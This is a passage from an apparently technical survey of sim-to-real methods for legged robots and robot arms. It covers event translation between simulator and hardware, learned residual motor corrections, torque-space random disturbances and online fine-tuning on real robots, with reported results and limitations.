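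Most learned models also rely on the assumption that recent motion reveals whatever hidden factors matter. Yao, Chang and Chen (2026) point out in *World Translation* that this assumption fails when a foot hits something without warning. The earlier motion gives no sign of the impact, so the model predicts an average of the possible outcomes.

A simulator can predict upcoming events because it tracks every object. Yao and colleagues therefore run a step in the simulator, compress what happened into a code, and translate it into a code for the same event on the real robot. A decoder turns the translated code into a corrected next state, which replaces the simulator's own. Nobody can reproduce the same contact in simulation and reality, so they train the translation without matched pairs, by requiring that translating a code to the other domain and back returns the original.

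They tested this on a Go2 carrying a box with a ball rolling freely inside, a load that no fixed mass or centre of mass describes. After 20 minutes of real recordings and further training, the robot's error in following turning commands fell from 0.25 to 0.18 rad/s. Retraining with ordinary domain randomisation raised it to 0.33, although that policy used less power. The test covered a single task, and the hardware comparison included no other learned model.

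Yao and colleagues state that the method needs a simulator that already contains the effect, at least roughly. Without a ball in the simulated box, there would have been no event to translate.

### Correcting the simulator instead of replacing it

A residual correction keeps the simulator and trains a small network to fix its errors. For the block, the network would receive the speed and output an extra force. Recordings between 1 and 3 m/s would teach it to output −2v. A policy trained in the corrected simulator would learn to push with 10 + 2v newtons without re-estimating friction, and would also learn how far a coasting block actually slides. Above 3 m/s, the network would be extrapolating, so its output could be wrong.

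Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, apply this to the motors of the G1 humanoid. Their network adjusts the target angle sent to each joint, using only that joint's last 60 milliseconds of motion. They reset the simulator to a recorded state, replay the recorded commands for about half a second, and train the correction to make the simulated joints move like the real ones. In symbols, the correction δ minimises

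E ‖ f(s, a) − f_sim(s, a + δ) ‖²,

where f is the real robot's next state and f_sim the simulator's.

Resetting the simulator was the hard part. Simulated feet have to sink slightly into the ground to hold the robot up, and raising the body by 2 mm halves the supporting force. If the replay starts with the wrong force, the network learns to compensate for the bad start instead of for the motor. Fey and colleagues trained more networks that use the robot's joint and motion sensors to estimate how far each foot should sink. With these estimates, 97% of the policies' runs in a simulated test lasted 20 seconds without a fall, up from 50%.

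Fey and colleagues collected only 6.5 minutes of walking data, but their correction to the simulator also helped with other movements. Compared with policies trained in the uncorrected simulator with extra randomisation, a reasonably strong baseline, policies trained with the correction ran the robot at about the same speed with 20% less torque and had 43% less error when pulling with a set force. When they trained both kinds of policy to jump higher, the one without the correction failed on landing. They think it had learned to exploit errors in the simulated motors.

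The correction assumes the simulator is right about everything except the motors. It also treats each joint separately, so it misses the effects motors have on one another, and it ignores motor temperature. *TAM* adds that learned motor models may need refitting when the hardware or payload goes beyond the recorded data.

Extra flexibility hurts when the equations are already adequate. Dao and Fern compared both cases in simulation. When the target robot differed only in six friction and armature values, fitting those six restored nearly all the lost performance, while networks with about a hundred weights per joint at best matched the original policy. When the robot had the spring on one leg, which the fitted parameters could not reproduce, the networks recovered the performance. The parameter search did not settle in that case, and kept widening because no value was clearly better than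 another. An unstable fit like that is another practical sign of structural misspecification.

Flexible corrections can also reproduce a failure for the wrong reason. If the recordings consist mostly of falls, a network can match them by making the simulated robot fall in any way. Dao and Fern found no principled way to learn from such data.

### Random disturbances

Random disturbances require no real data. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) starts from the observation that randomising parameters is equivalent to adding a disturbance to the joint torques, whose form the simulator fixes. The block shows why the form matters. If the simulator uses a mass m′ and friction μ′, its equation is the same as that of the 2 kg block with an added force:

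2a = F − 6 − [(m′ − 2)a + (10μ′m′ − 6)].

The term in brackets depends on acceleration and a constant but not on speed, so no range of masses and friction coefficients, however wide, will produce drag. The 2025 paper makes the same argument about robot joints, where simple motor models leave out friction that changes at low speed and torque that varies with the motor's position. It addresses this by disturbing the torques directly.

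Simulating random forces of up to 6 N in either direction would cover the drag on the block at speeds up to 3 m/s. The policy would learn to push harder whenever the block falls behind its target speed, but it would not learn the drag itself. This approach assumes that the missing force is no larger than the simulated ones and that correcting errors after they happen is good enough. Such correction was often good enough for reaching and pushing on the Sawyer arm used by Valassakis and colleagues.

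### Practising on the robot

The most direct remedy is to continue training the policy on the hardware. This needs no model of the missing effect, but the simplest approach often fails. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a Franka arm with a camera, a four-legged Go1 and a fast model race car, and traces the failures to the critic. A critic trained in simulation predicts future reward inaccurately at first on the real robot, and updates based on those predictions damage a working policy.

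One solution keeps earlier experience in the training data, gives the critic time to adjust before the policy changes, and then changes the policy slowly. It also carries over the training algorithm's internal state instead of resetting it.

*SLowRL* (2026) limits how much of the policy can change by training only a low-rank correction to each weight matrix. In its experiments, rank one was enough. For a 128-by-128 matrix, this means training 256 numbers instead of 16,384. A separate recovery policy takes over to keep the robot safe. On a real Go2 learning to jump and trot, the method needed 46.5% less training time than a standard algorithm and caused almost no safety violations.

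Training on the real robot assumes that the reward can be measured there, which is often difficult. Dao and Fern's simulated reward used the robot's body speed and foot contacts, but the real Go2 measured neither, so they evaluated their policies by measuring by hand where the robot stopped, to within about 5 cm. Training on the robot also assumes that the robot can survive its mistakes and that conditions stay the same while it learns. A policy trained on an oily floor may need more training after the floor is cleaned.
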